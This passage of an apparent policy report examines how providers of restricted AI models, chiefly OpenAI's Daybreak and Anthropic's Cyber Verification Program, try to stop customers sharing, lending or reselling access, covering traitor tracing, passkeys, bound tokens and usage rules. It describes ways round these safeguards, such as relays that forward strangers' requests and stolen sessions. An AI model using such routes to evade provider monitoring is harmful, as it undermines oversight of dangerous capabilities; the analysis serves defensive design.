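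In some encryption systems, a message can be decrypted only if a set number of people act together. Without tracing, a group of that size could build a pirate decoder without its members risking identification. Cryptographers introduced tracing for such systems in 2024, but the early schemes either grew in size at least as fast as the cube root of the number of people or relied on program obfuscation. *Optimal Threshold Traitor Tracing* (Das, Datta and colleagues, 2025) presents the first schemes that avoid both drawbacks. They trace groups of any size, and their keys and messages grow polynomially in the logarithm of the number of people. *Collusion-Resistant Quantum Secure Key Leasing Beyond Decryption* (2025) defines a form of tracing that also works on pirate programs running on a quantum computer.

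### Conditions behind the proofs

All these guarantees depend on conditions that an investigator may not be able to meet. The tracer needs the leaked key or a working decoder, and for black-box tracing must be able to send the decoder as many test messages as the procedure requires. Every user must have a different key, and there must be a record of who received which. The proofs also assume that the pirate has limited computing power and, if the scheme has a collusion bound, no more keys than the bound allows. The decoder must succeed often enough to be worth tracing. Boneh and colleagues also assume that it is stateless, meaning that its response to one test doesn't depend on earlier tests, though other researchers have extended tracing to some stateful decoders.

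*ZK-Trace* (2026) gives an experimental example of a collusion bound. Several monitoring stations share a machine learning model that detects interference with satellite navigation. Each station's copy has its own hidden mark, so that the tracer can identify the source of a leaked copy. When one station leaked its copy, the tracer identified it in all 100 trials on each dataset with 10 stations, and in all 400 trials with 40. The researchers designed the marks to handle two colluding leakers, and the tracer succeeded against every pair tested. It succeeded less often against larger groups.

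### Passing on the programme instead of the key

A subscriber can also keep the key and pass on the decrypted programme. Traitor tracing does not cover this, because no key has leaked and there is no pirate decoder to examine. Pinkas explains that researchers felt able to leave this problem aside because a pirate has to pay far more than a legitimate broadcaster to distribute programmes in time for people to watch them, whereas a key is short and easy to send.

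This reasoning does not apply to AI models. A model's answer is often a few pages of text that cost almost nothing to forward. The recipient may also want only that one answer, whereas a television viewer will want another programme tomorrow.

Other methods trace the content itself, using a hidden mark (a watermark or fingerprint) that remains after decryption. Pinkas notes that these methods take more resources than key tracing and offer weaker guarantees, because they work only if the distributor can put different marks into different copies of the same data. For AI, marks that identify a person are rarer than marks that identify a model. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) reviews the existing watermarks for generated text and finds that, at best, they prove which model produced it, and thousands of customers may use that model.

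*TRACE* (2026) proposes hiding a mark in the sequence of actions an AI agent takes. It is intended for resale cases where a middleman controls the logs. It includes exact formulas for the scores an unmarked record would produce by chance, which an investigator could use to limit the risk of a false accusation. Limiting that risk is harder when the only evidence is that a text resembles a model's style.

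### From decoders to API accounts

A provider of a hosted model can identify a key without this mathematics, because it logs which account each request came from. Anthropic's Usage and Cost API lets customers break down their own usage by key, in intervals as short as a minute. According to OpenAI's documentation, a cancelled key stops working within a few seconds.

The logs also record some sharing that traitor tracing misses. If Alice, the security engineer from the earlier example, keeps her key but sends a request for a friend, the provider logs the request under her account. A broadcaster has no comparable record when a subscriber decrypts a programme for someone else. But the log does not show that the request was for a friend, and if Alice forwards an answer she got last month for her own work, there is no new request to log.

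It is still difficult to connect a place where people buy access with the accounts that supply it. The television company has the pirate decoder and needs to find the key, whereas the AI provider has all the keys in its logs but may not know which of them a reseller is using. If the reseller runs a relay, buyers deal only with the relay, and the provider sees requests that seem to come from ordinary customers. *Who Owns This Agent?* describes the same division of knowledge for AI agents that people meet online. An outsider who sees an agent can't identify its account without the vendor, because accounts exist only in the vendor's records, and the vendor can't tell which of its many sessions the outsider saw.

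Black-box tracing suggests a way to combine the two. An investigator could buy access from a reseller and send a request that the provider can recognise in its logs. One request might be enough to identify an account, whereas the four-user example above needed thousands of trials for each kind of message. The investigator would learn only which account served that request, and the reseller may have others. Like traitor tracing, this method is meant to find at least one source, but not necessarily all of them.

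The distributor then has to identify the person behind the account. Boneh and colleagues expect the distributor to take legal action against the owner of the key that their procedure identifies, but the procedure outputs a number between 1 and N. The distributor has to look up the matching name in its own records, and the proof does not cover the accuracy of those records. If the account holder signed up with someone else's documents, even a correct trace leads to the wrong person.

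A customer accused by the provider may also want to see the evidence. The provider creates the API keys and keeps the only logs, so an outsider has to trust its account of what they contain. Cryptographers have ways to reduce this dependence. In Branco and colleagues' proposed system, users generate their own keys and register only the public part, and anyone can run the tracing procedure. *ZK-Trace* includes a proof that lets a third party check the evidence against a station. Providers of tiered access could apply the same principle, for instance by letting an independent auditor inspect the logs before they name a customer to the police.

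Correctly identifying whose key was leaked does not show whether that person sold the key or lost it. Boneh and colleagues prove that the pirate "must have had" the key. Their proof does not depend on how the pirate got it, and in their own example the pirate extracts it by hacking a player. The proof establishes only that the key was in the decoder, although the word "traitor" suggests guilt.

In *A Secure Traitor Tracing Scheme against Key Exposure*, Ogawa, Imai and Hanaoka treat betrayal and accidental loss as separate problems. They wanted television subscribers to be able to carry a key outside the home, where they might lose it. In their scheme, a master key stays in a secure device at home and helps produce temporary keys, each valid for one period. Someone who finds a lost temporary key can use it only until its period ends. If subscribers deliberately build a pirate decoder, the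 tracer reads a user's identity from the key inside it.

Tracing a leaked key shows which user it was issued to, but not whether that user sold it or lost it. An AI provider that traces a resold credential to Alice needs other evidence to tell which happened, such as payments from the reseller, signs of a break-in on her computer, or a theft report she made before anyone asked her about the key.

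## Theory and standards: making a credential hard to hand over

Tracing identifies Alice only after a stranger has used her credential, so a provider would prefer a credential that she cannot or will not hand over. Cryptography alone cannot stop her because, as Kiayias and Tang (2013) explain in *How to Keep a Secret*, the owner of the key is the adversary. She has the key, so nobody can prevent her from writing a program that uses it for someone else, though a designer may be able to deter her.

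Published designs take two approaches. Some deter sharing by ensuring that a user who gives away her key also gives away something she values. Others use special hardware or short lifetimes to make the credential hard to copy.

### Keys that expose their owner

*Digital Signets* (Dwork, Lotspiech and Naor, 1996) describes a scheme to prevent customers from redistributing software, films and music they have paid for. A company selling an encrypted film takes a number that the customer wants to keep private, such as her credit card number, and uses it to compute a short string called a signet. Her player combines the number and the signet to produce a very long key, which decrypts the film.

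A customer who wants to help a pirate can send the two short inputs, but this gives the pirate her card number. Otherwise she has to send the long key or the film itself, which takes a channel with about as much capacity as the company's own. The scheme therefore needs what Dwork and colleagues call an incompressible function, whose long output nobody can compress into a short message without revealing the input.

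The penalty applies to the key, not the decrypted content, so like traitor tracing it does nothing about a customer who forwards a model's answer.

Kiayias and Tang's 2013 design embeds private data in the owner's public key. The data stays hidden unless she shares her ability to decrypt. Anyone who receives a decryption program from her, even one that works only some of the time, can recover the data. *Traitor Deterring Schemes* (Kiayias and Tang, 2015) extends the idea to broadcasts with many subscribers. Each subscriber deposits private information, or even bitcoin, as collateral before receiving a key. If some subscribers build a pirate decoder, anyone who obtains it can recover at least one builder's collateral by testing the decoder from outside. The pirate's own customers can therefore find and punish a culprit, a job that traitor tracing leaves to the authority.

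Kiayias and Tang also proved that such a deterrent can work against pirates who transmit a small enough fraction of the content, but not against those who transmit a somewhat larger fraction.

### Lending one credential and losing them all

Deterrence matters most where tracing is unavailable. In an anonymous credential system, a user can prove that she holds a subscription or a driving licence without revealing who she is, and organisations cannot link her visits to one another. Lysyanskaya, Rivest and colleagues, in *Pseudonym Systems*, observe that earlier systems did little to discourage users from buying one subscription and sharing it with all their friends. They write that they cannot prevent this, so they require that anyone who receives a usable credential also receives, in effect, the owner's master secret key. If the owner signs legal and financial documents with the same key,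 a friend who has it can forge her signature.

This works only for people who have a valuable key outside the system. In 2001 Camenisch and Lysyanskaya pointed out in *An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation* that such a key "does not always exist". They proposed an alternative called all-or-nothing sharing, in which a user who shares one credential in the system shares all the others.

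Alice chooses a master secret, x. At each organisation she has a second secret, s, and the organisation knows her by the tag a^x · b^s, where a and b are public numbers. She needs both secrets to prove that a credential is hers. When she registers, she encrypts x and s under a public key whose private key is x. She then proves to the organisation that she encrypted the right values, without revealing them or the public key. The organisation publishes the encrypted secrets alongside the credential it issues to her.

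If Alice gives Bob her master secret so that he can use one credential, he can also decrypt her entries in the organisations' public records and use everything else she holds. This protection requires modest computation and storage. Registration takes about 200 large exponentiations, compared with about 22 for the most demanding step of proving possession in the basic system, and the organisation stores about 3 kilobytes for each user. The theory was harder, because the usual definitions of secure encryption do not cover a key that encrypts itself. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya had to define a stronger kind of encryption, and they proved their version secure only in a model that treats a hash function as perfectly random.

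Their abstract overstates the protocol's protection by claiming that a user who lets a friend use one credential once gives him the ability to use them all. Bob gains this ability only if he learns x, and Alice can carry out the proof for him without telling him x.

Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's single-use credentials limit how often Alice can answer on a friend's behalf. To show one, she receives a random number c from the verifier and replies with r = c·x + s. One reply reveals nothing useful, because s masks x, but two replies with the same credential expose x. Suppose x is 7 and s is 20. Alice replies 41 for c = 3 and 55 for c = 5. The replies differ by 14 and the values of c by 2, so anyone who sees both exchanges can divide 14 by 2 to find x. Alice can still use a credential for a friend's request, but she then has one fewer for herself.

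### What the owner has to lose

All these designs assume that the user has something to lose and doesn't trust the recipient to leave it alone. Goldreich, Pfitzmann and Rivest, in *Self-Delegation with Controlled Propagation*, give the example of a user who would happily share a subscription, but not if the recipient could also withdraw money from her bank account. She might still share it with someone she trusts, such as her husband. The deterrent is stronger when the buyer is an anonymous stranger, provided that the seller uses the account in her ordinary life. A seller who opened the account to sell it has nothing else in it to lose. Lysyanskaya and colleagues therefore need an authority to check that every user has a real stake, and warn that a dishonest authority could admit "users who have nothing to lose in the outside world".

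An ordinary API key already carries a mild penalty of this kind, because whoever holds it can run up charges on the owner's account. A seller can cover that risk by charging buyers in advance, but she could not easily cover the loss of her legal signature that way.

A penalty built into the key also falls on victims of theft. Goldreich and colleagues consider a traveller who does not want to store her main key on her laptop, so she creates secondary keys with limited powers, such as one for each day. If a single secondary key revealed the main key, anyone who stole the laptop would get the main key too, but if secondary keys revealed nothing, she could share them with friends without risk. The scheme cannot treat a thief and a friend differently, because both hold the same information. Goldreich and colleagues compromise by making a few secondary keys reveal little or nothing about the main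 key and many reveal all of it.

In one version, each secondary key reveals a fixed number of bits of the main key. If the main key has 256 bits and each secondary key reveals 8, a recipient needs about 32 secondary keys to recover it. Another version reveals nothing up to a threshold number of secondary keys, which might be 3, 10 or 100. Users want a higher threshold than service providers do. If a single answer from a restricted model could do harm, even a threshold of 3 is too high.

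Goldreich and colleagues also describe a "statutory" alternative, in which a court punishes users who passed on their keys and may reward people who report them. Unlike a mathematical scheme, a court can consider whether the keys were stolen, but it is slower and more expensive.

The built-in penalties can also harm honest users. A user who never shares her credential can remain anonymous, but signets and collateral require her to entrust sensitive information to a scheme that will release it under certain conditions, which a burglar or a software fault could trigger. People without a credit card, spare money or a legally recognised signing key would have nothing to deposit. All-or-nothing sharing does not exclude people in this way, but a person who relies more on the system loses more in a single theft.

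### One passkey login, step by step

A passkey is a pair of keys that replaces a password. The private key signs messages, and anyone with the public key can check the signatures. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the current standard from the body that sets technical rules for the web, calls the device or program that holds the private key an authenticator. The authenticator may be part of a phone or laptop, or a separate security key that plugs into one. When Alice registers, it creates the pair and sends only the public key to the provider. The standard expects the private key to stay hidden from everyone, "not even to the owner of the authenticator" excepted. She later logs in as follows:

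1. Alice opens the provider's site, and the server sends her browser a challenge, which is a fresh random value. W3C's sample code uses 32 bytes.
2. The browser passes the challenge to the authenticator, together with the address of the site that is asking.
3. The authenticator asks Alice for a fingerprint, a PIN or a touch.
4. It signs a message that covers the challenge and the site's address, and the browser returns the signature.
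5. The server finds the public key that Alice registered and checks the signature. If it is valid, the server treats the request as coming from her account.
6. The server does whatever it would do after any other successful login. Usually it sets a cookie, a string that the browser sends with later requests so that Alice doesn't have to log in again.

An eavesdropper who records the signature cannot use it again, because the next login has a different challenge. A fake site cannot pass it on to the real one, because the signature covers the address. If the private key cannot leave the device, the login has these effects on the four routes to an unauthorised user:

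| Route | Effect of a passkey that cannot leave its device |
|---|---|
| Key sharing | Alice cannot send anyone a copy, but she can hand over the device |
| Lending use | None |
| Theft | Stops phishing and remote copying of the login key, but not theft of the cookie set in step 6 |
| False or rented identity | None, because the passkey belongs to whoever registered it |

The login closes most of the theft route and the cheapest form of key sharing.

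The fingerprint check gives the provider limited evidence of who is logging in. The authenticator performs the check locally and sends the server only confirmation that it succeeded. This protects privacy because the provider never holds the fingerprint. But W3C notes that several people may have enrolled fingerprints on one device or know the same PIN, and that the server cannot distinguish between them. If the provider instead compared a live image of Alice's face with her identity document at every login, it would have better evidence of who was present. But it would have to process her biometric data repeatedly, and some legitimate users would refuse or fail the check. Even then, the provider would not know whether Alice was asking a question for someone else.

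### Passkeys that people can copy

Phone and computer makers copy many passkeys to other devices through the cloud so that a user who loses a phone does not lose her accounts. NIST's *Syncable Authenticators*, an appendix to the US government's standard for logging in, points out that copying inherently makes a key exportable. NIST therefore excludes these passkeys from the highest of its three levels of assurance and allows them at the middle one.

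Some systems also let users give a passkey to another person. Apple's *Share passwords and passkeys securely with AirDrop on Mac* explains how to send one to someone nearby if each person is in the other's contacts. The copy then syncs to the recipient's other devices. In *How to disable sharing of passkeys*, stefan, a developer at a financial institution, asked whether a bank could switch this off, because criminals might trick its customers into sharing. Argun Tekant, an Apple engineer, described the safeguards and replied that developers could not mark their passkeys as unsharable. The safeguards make it difficult to trick a victim but do little to hinder two people who have agreed to share.

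An employer has more control over passkey sharing than a public website does. Apple's *Passkeys* mentions tools that restrict sharing and syncing on managed accounts, and NIST considers such tools effective within an organisation. For services open to the public, NIST advises operators to assume that users may share any passkey that can sync. It adds that "any authenticator can be shared by a user who is determined to share it", including one-time codes and login prompts on a phone.

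A provider can refuse passkeys that sync, because each passkey carries a permanent flag showing whether its authenticator allows copying. Some authenticators also supply attestation, a signed statement from the manufacturer identifying the type of device. Few consumer products offer this, and NIST warns that a public service that requires it will probably push people to weaker methods, such as codes sent by phone. A small programme for vetted professionals can be stricter. OpenAI, for example, requires a hardware-backed passkey from individual members of its cybersecurity programme. But researchers who cannot obtain a security key, or who lose their only one, are locked out.

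### Tokens for the requests that follow

A passkey always requires a person to do something, so it cannot authenticate a program that runs overnight. Programs use API keys or access tokens instead. Most of these are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who presents them.

A provider can shorten the life of credentials. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access, lets a program exchange a client ID and a secret for a token that soon expires. A sample token in the standards lasts 2,677 seconds, or about 45 minutes. Someone who steals only the token can use it until it expires, but someone who receives the ID and the secret can keep requesting new tokens until the provider cancels the secret.

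The provider can also bind a token to a private key, so that a copied token is useless without the key. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (RFC 8705), by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, describes how to do this through the encrypted connection between the program and the server. When the program connects, it presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The token contains a hash, or short fingerprint, of that certificate, and the server rejects any request in which the fingerprint doesn't match the certificate on the connection.

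Some programs, especially those that run inside a browser, cannot easily use certificates. In *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (RFC 9449), Fett, Campbell and colleagues instead have the program attach a new signature to every request. The signature covers the type of request, the address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The server can also require the signature to cover an unpredictable value that the server supplies, so that nobody can prepare signatures in advance.

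Both standards address leaked or stolen tokens. An owner who wants to share can pass on the private key with the token, unless the key is kept in hardware or other storage that does not release it. Fett and colleagues also set aside a harder case, in which an attacker runs code inside the legitimate program and has it sign whatever the attacker wants, without ever copying the key. They see "most likely no feasible defense" at this level except keeping such code out, which a provider can hardly do when the person running the code is the program's owner.

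The signature does not cover the body of the request, which would include the prompt in a request to a model. Signing the body would protect the prompt from alteration but would not show who wrote it.

### Okta's claim

Okta, which sells login systems, recommended in July 2026 that AI providers require a passkey from everyone who opens an account. It described a passkey as a hardware-bound credential that "cannot be farmed, shared, or bulk-provisioned". Okta was writing about sign-ups, where its main concern is bots that open accounts in bulk to collect free credit.

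For sign-up, the claim is partly right. Requiring a passkey adds work to each registration, and Okta had not seen passkeys in any sign-up fraud campaign it tracked. That is weak evidence, because fraudsters have no reason to use passkeys where providers do not require them. The W3C standard allows software-only authenticators, so only some passkeys are "hardware-bound", and a provider needs attestation to know which. A provider also cannot tell from passkeys alone that two accounts belong to two people. Okta concedes that the requirement will not stop a determined human from creating an account.

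People can share the passkeys they use to log in if those passkeys sync, as Apple's instructions show. They can't share a private key that cannot leave a security key, but they can give someone the security key itself.

The passkey plays no part in the API calls that follow. For those calls, Okta advises providers to replace static API keys, which it calls "the currency of the gray market", with short-lived tokens. It also warns that "any token that can be copied into a file and shared" will eventually reach that market. By the same reasoning, the client secret that a program exchanges for those tokens will reach it too. Okta's advice would hinder bots and limit the damage from leaks, but it would do much less against a verified customer who sells access.

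### Preventing copying and preventing lending

Suppose a provider combined the strictest of these measures. Alice would log in with a security key that cannot release its private key, and her program would sign every request with another key held in hardware. A copy of her token would then be useless to a stranger. But if Alice's program forwards the stranger's question, the request passes every check, because the login is genuine, the signature is valid and the request comes from her own computer. These checks test whether the credential is in the right place, so they cannot detect that Alice is using it for someone else.

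The penalties described earlier do not apply here either. They take effect when the recipient obtains the key or a program that contains it, but the stranger receives only an answer. To detect lending, a provider has to look at other evidence, such as the content and pattern of the requests.

Binding makes lending more burdensome than selling a copied key. Alice has to keep her device or program running, and the stranger loses access as soon as she stops. All the traffic passes through equipment that she controls, where the provider can count and limit it. If the provider requires her to touch the security key for each new session, she has to be available every time. That requirement would also burden an honest security engineer whose program needs to scan for flaws at night.

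Binding also makes a trace more informative. If a provider finds a stranger's requests under a copy of Alice's API key, she can plausibly reply that someone stole it. According to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, nobody can copy or extract a hardware-backed key remotely. If each request needed a signature from such a key, the provider could rule out a leaked copy. It would still have to consider that someone had taken the device or was controlling her computer. Examining the device might show which.

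## The published rules of the tiered programmes

Hardware cannot stop a customer from lending her access to someone else, so a provider also needs rules and a way to notice when customers break them. OpenAI and Anthropic publish many of their rules in application forms, help pages and contracts. These documents are good evidence of how the companies designed their tiers, including which facts they check and whose assurances they accept. They are less useful for learning what customers do once they have access, because customers who sell it agreed to the same terms as everyone else.

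### OpenAI: identity first, then the login

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, together with GPT-5.3-Codex, its most capable model for security work at the time. Individuals who passed an automated identity check were refused less often, and OpenAI offered more permissive models by invitation. On 14 April it added tiers for customers willing to prove more about themselves. Members of the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse fewer security requests and to examine compiled programs without their source code. By then OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

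On 7 May OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares OpenAI's levels of access using two sample requests. The first was for a working attack on a published software flaw, to check that a repair had succeeded. GPT-5.5 refused this for an ordinary user but wrote the attack for a verified defender. The second was to run the attack against a live server. GPT-5.5 refused even the verified defender, whereas GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to do it and tried it on a local test service. OpenAI did not expect the Cyber version to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5, so an outsider who bought a credential for it would be paying mainly for a model that refuses fewer requests.

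OpenAI later tightened its login requirements. On 30 April, *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announced an optional setting that replaces passwords with passkeys or physical security keys, shortens login sessions, and ends account recovery by email or text message. From 1 June, individuals had to turn it on to use the most permissive cyber models, though a passkey stored in software was still enough. OpenAI then announced that individual members would need a hardware-backed passkey from 1 September. Those without one would return to standard access, Biometric Update reported. OpenAI's help page now gives 1 October as the deadline for existing members.

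OpenAI currently accepts only certified security keys that cannot export their private key, and it checks the key's model through attestation when a member registers it. It names two key models that do not qualify. Members also need a second way to log in, which can be another passkey. The help page requires members to have a hardware key but does not explicitly require them to use it at every login. Unless OpenAI asks for the hardware key when a member opens a restricted AI model, the account is only as hard to share as the weaker of the two login methods.

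The rules also burden honest members. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, someone who loses every login method and every recovery key may lose the account permanently, because support staff cannot restore it.

When OpenAI announced the June rule, it let organisations attest instead that their single sign-on, which employees use to log in to all their work software, resists phishing. OpenAI does not offer Advanced Account Security for enterprise-managed accounts, so it has to depend on the employer's system. Under the spring rules, OpenAI set the login requirements for individual researchers but could accept an organisation's attestation for its whole staff.

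The programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers. When OpenAI introduced them, The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels* reported that Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and that Daybreak Red adds models trained for security research and testing. What a member can do also depends on the model. GPT-6 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for Blue members, and Red members need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

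### Anthropic: from invited partners to verified customers

Anthropic began in April 2026 by giving Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 invited partners that look after important software, in a scheme called Project Glasswing. By June these partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements.

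Anthropic had to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 within days of releasing them that month, because the US government had barred foreign users from both models. Anthropic had no immediate way to verify its users' identities, so it shut off access for everyone, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*. After the government lifted the export controls, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations.

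In August Anthropic tried to give more defenders the benefit of Mythos 5 without giving them direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when a user can steer a model directly, and much lower when the user receives only a specific output, such as a software patch. Anthropic put Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs, and began working with security firms to build the model into their own products. This design limits the usefulness of a shared login, because a stranger who borrows one can run the scanner but cannot give the model other instructions. A list of unrepaired flaws could still help an attacker.

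Direct access now runs through the Cyber Verification Program. It previously had a single level, covering the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. Since October, Anthropic has offered three tiers, which also include Mythos models:

- Defense Access covers work such as responding to break-ins, analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real. Individuals can apply as well as organisations.
- Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on an organisation's systems to test their defences. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users.
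- Specialized Access covers similar tests on systems such as power grids and transfers between banks, for up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews every applicant with the US government, though it moved existing Glasswing members into this tier without a new review for current models.

Life scientists apply to a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, one of the two routes to the current model, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Approval for security work changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so the biology safeguards would still apply to a stranger using Alice's account. Anthropic developed the life sciences program with the US government and had enrolled its first participants when it published *Expanding support for scientists*.

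### What the companies check, and whose word they take

The table compares the two cybersecurity programmes as the companies described them in the second half of 2026.

| | OpenAI: Daybreak | Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes checked | Identity, age and region for individuals; organisation, contact person and intended use for companies | Photo ID for individuals; business registration and security work for organisations; proof of testing experience for Red Team Access |
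| Who vouches | Government documents for individuals; the employer for its staff | The same, plus accreditation bodies and public registries for testing firms; the US government joins reviews for Specialized Access |
| What binds the credential | A hardware key for individuals; a project's API key for programs; registered network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber | API keys that expire within seven days for Defense Access, until 15 December; no API keys, and company-controlled devices, in the higher tiers |
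| What the company monitors | Signs of suspicious cyber activity, with less visibility under zero data retention | Prompts and answers, with human review of automated flags by default |
| Terms on sharing | Organisations may not share credentials, or share or sell the capabilities, without written consent | Individual access covers one person; organisations need approval to serve customers |
| What ends or suspends access | False information, misuse, or a missing hardware key for individuals; OpenAI has wide discretion | Policy violations, unapproved customer service, or too many users in a higher tier |

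Both companies verify an organisation and the person who applies on its behalf, then leave much of the choice of users to the organisation. In Anthropic's programme, an administrator can add people without a new application. On the Team plan, approval automatically covers every user, but in the higher tiers new users must belong to the team named in the application. If an organisation exceeds its limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose their special access until it is back within the limit. An employer knows its staff far better than Anthropic could, but Anthropic's record of each user then rests on the employer's claim.

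Anthropic looks for evidence that is hard to fake when it reviews applications for Red Team Access. A testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or public credit for finding a recent flaw. A small firm without either must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers, and supply a client reference or similar proof of recent work. Anthropic prefers links it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough. These requirements may discourage resale, because a firm that loses its approval cannot quickly set up another that qualifies.

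Software enforces some of the conditions in the table, while others are promises by the organisation. Anthropic's console keeps a workspace inactive until its API key settings meet the rules. But Anthropic asks the organisation to attest that it has background checks, organisation-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. An organisation that wants to resell access could attest to the same things.

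OpenAI's terms for biology research come closest to addressing a complicit employee. The company asks organisations to declare that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls such as periodic reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for insider threats. Organisations must also report suspected unauthorised access within 24 hours. Like the nurse's colleagues in the hospital example, people in the same laboratory may notice something that OpenAI cannot see from its servers.

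### Sharing, selling and standing in the middle

OpenAI's contract for organisations in the cybersecurity programme appears in English on *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, an Albanian version of the application page that uses the programme's earlier name. Without OpenAI's written consent, customers may not make their credentials available to third parties (key sharing) or "share or sell access to the capabilities" to third parties (lending use). For customers approved under the government version of the programme, OpenAI rules out resale and proxying (forwarding other people's requests).

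The same contract gives customers reasons to guard their credentials. Customers are responsible for everything anyone does with their credentials, and must tell OpenAI immediately if they suspect unauthorised use. OpenAI may suspend access without a refund. If someone uses the credentials in breach of the terms and an injured third party brings a claim as a result, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. That liability could be a serious threat to a company with assets, but would matter much less to a shell company or a seller OpenAI cannot find.

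Under Anthropic's main rule, security firms need separate approval for each service they provide to their own customers with the model. A firm may also apply to offer a "constrained" product, whose users can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts. It can remove a firm from the programme for serving customers without approval.

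On 21 October 2026 OpenAI extended a similar principle beyond its restricted tiers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force from 20 November, require prior review and approval for anyone who runs a "model-access intermediary platform" or another service that lets third parties use its models directly. An application does not need approval merely because it uses a model to power its own features. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026), OpenAI's examples of intermediaries are AI gateways and model routers, which pass each request to one of several models. An approved intermediary must apply safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards and investigate suspected misuse.

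The rule partly reverses a decision from November 2022, when OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications and said it would monitor for violations instead. Monitoring works less well when users go through an intermediary, because requests from many people arrive under one account.

An operator who resells access secretly is unlikely to apply for approval. The rule still helps OpenAI act against such an operator, because running an unapproved relay is now a violation in itself, whatever its customers ask. OpenAI must first find the relay, and it must also distinguish a feature from direct access to the model. A chat program that passes users' questions to a model with little alteration could count as either.

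### The hardware key and the overnight program

*OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*, by an analyst at the research firm Forrester, objects that the new login rule would either break automation or leave a security gap. If programs need a hardware passkey to reach the model, an authorised person has to be there to use it, and automated work may stop when nobody is. If some requests do not need the key, a thief can steal a logged-in session and keep using the model without it.

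OpenAI's documentation allows automated use. An organisation's owner switches on Daybreak for a particular project, and programs then authenticate with that project's API key. A developer can run OpenAI's coding tool unattended this way, and one of the guides listed in OpenAI's *Daybreak* covers automated workflows. Only the second half of Forrester's objection therefore applies to these requests, and it extends to API keys.

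OpenAI has partly reduced the risk. Advanced Account Security lets users review and end open sessions. It also shortens login sessions, but OpenAI does not give their length. The registered network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber make a stolen key harder to use elsewhere. Any login that sets a cookie is vulnerable to session theft, so Forrester is wrong to call it unique to OpenAI's case.

The objection also leaves out a middle course, which Anthropic has taken. The company does not allow API keys in its two higher tiers. Defense Access allows keys that expire within seven days, but will allow none from 15 December 2026. Programs will instead use workload identity federation, in which the customer's identity system confirms the program's identity and Anthropic issues a credential. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) describes these credentials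 as short-lived and limited in scope. A program can therefore run overnight without anyone using a hardware key.

Federation removes the credential that was easiest to resell. Under the seven-day rule, a buyer already had to return to the seller every week. With federation, the seller has to keep supplying temporary credentials or run a program that forwards the buyer's requests.

Forrester's practical complaints about hardware keys are stronger. Organisations have to buy, ship and replace them, people with limited dexterity or vision may struggle to use them, and some countries may have no supply. Forrester instead suggests software passkeys bound to a device, with a password manager that synchronises them. This would be easier for honest users, but people may be able to share synchronised passkeys, so it would do less to stop them selling access.

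### How much the provider can see

A provider's chance of detecting lending depends on how much of its customers' traffic it may keep and examine. Some business customers have zero-data-retention contracts, under which the provider does not keep their prompts and answers. OpenAI warned in April that it might restrict its permissive models for such customers. It raised the same concern about customers who reach its models through another company's platform, where it may know less about the user and the purpose of a request.

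Anthropic was stricter at first. When it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it required all prompts and answers to be kept for 30 days, overriding existing zero-retention agreements, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to catch new attacks and misuse spread over many requests. It promised not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. These records could also help reveal lending, for instance if one engineer's account suddenly served several unrelated projects. But if an investigation starts two months after a sale, the relevant prompts may be gone.

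By October Anthropic had made exceptions to its retention requirement. Organisations that hold an exemption can use the Cyber Verification Program for internal work without retention. Anthropic also plans a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would run automated checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

Access through cloud companies complicates this further. Customers who use Claude through Google Cloud's Agent Platform must link their project to Anthropic's verification portal and turn on data sharing with Anthropic. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support human review of automated safety flags, which the programme requires by default, so for now Anthropic admits only Bedrock customers that already have an exemption from retention. Anthropic has less to examine if an employee of one of these customers lends out access, though the customers may well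 be trustworthy.

### Whether the rules work

A useful test would compare the number of verified accounts that lost access for sharing with an estimate of how many customers were sharing. OpenAI's troubleshooting page and Anthropic's programme page explain how access can end, but neither gives the number of accounts that lost it for sharing. A low number alone could mean either that few customers share access or that the company catches few of those who do.

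OpenAI has disclosed one failure at an earlier stage, a technical fault in its verification process. It removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts and invited their holders to reapply. On the help page, it does not give the number of accounts or say whether anyone gained access without qualifying. The episode shows that a fault can cause a wrong value to be recorded for an account, and that the provider can withdraw access once it notices.

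### Who chooses the defenders

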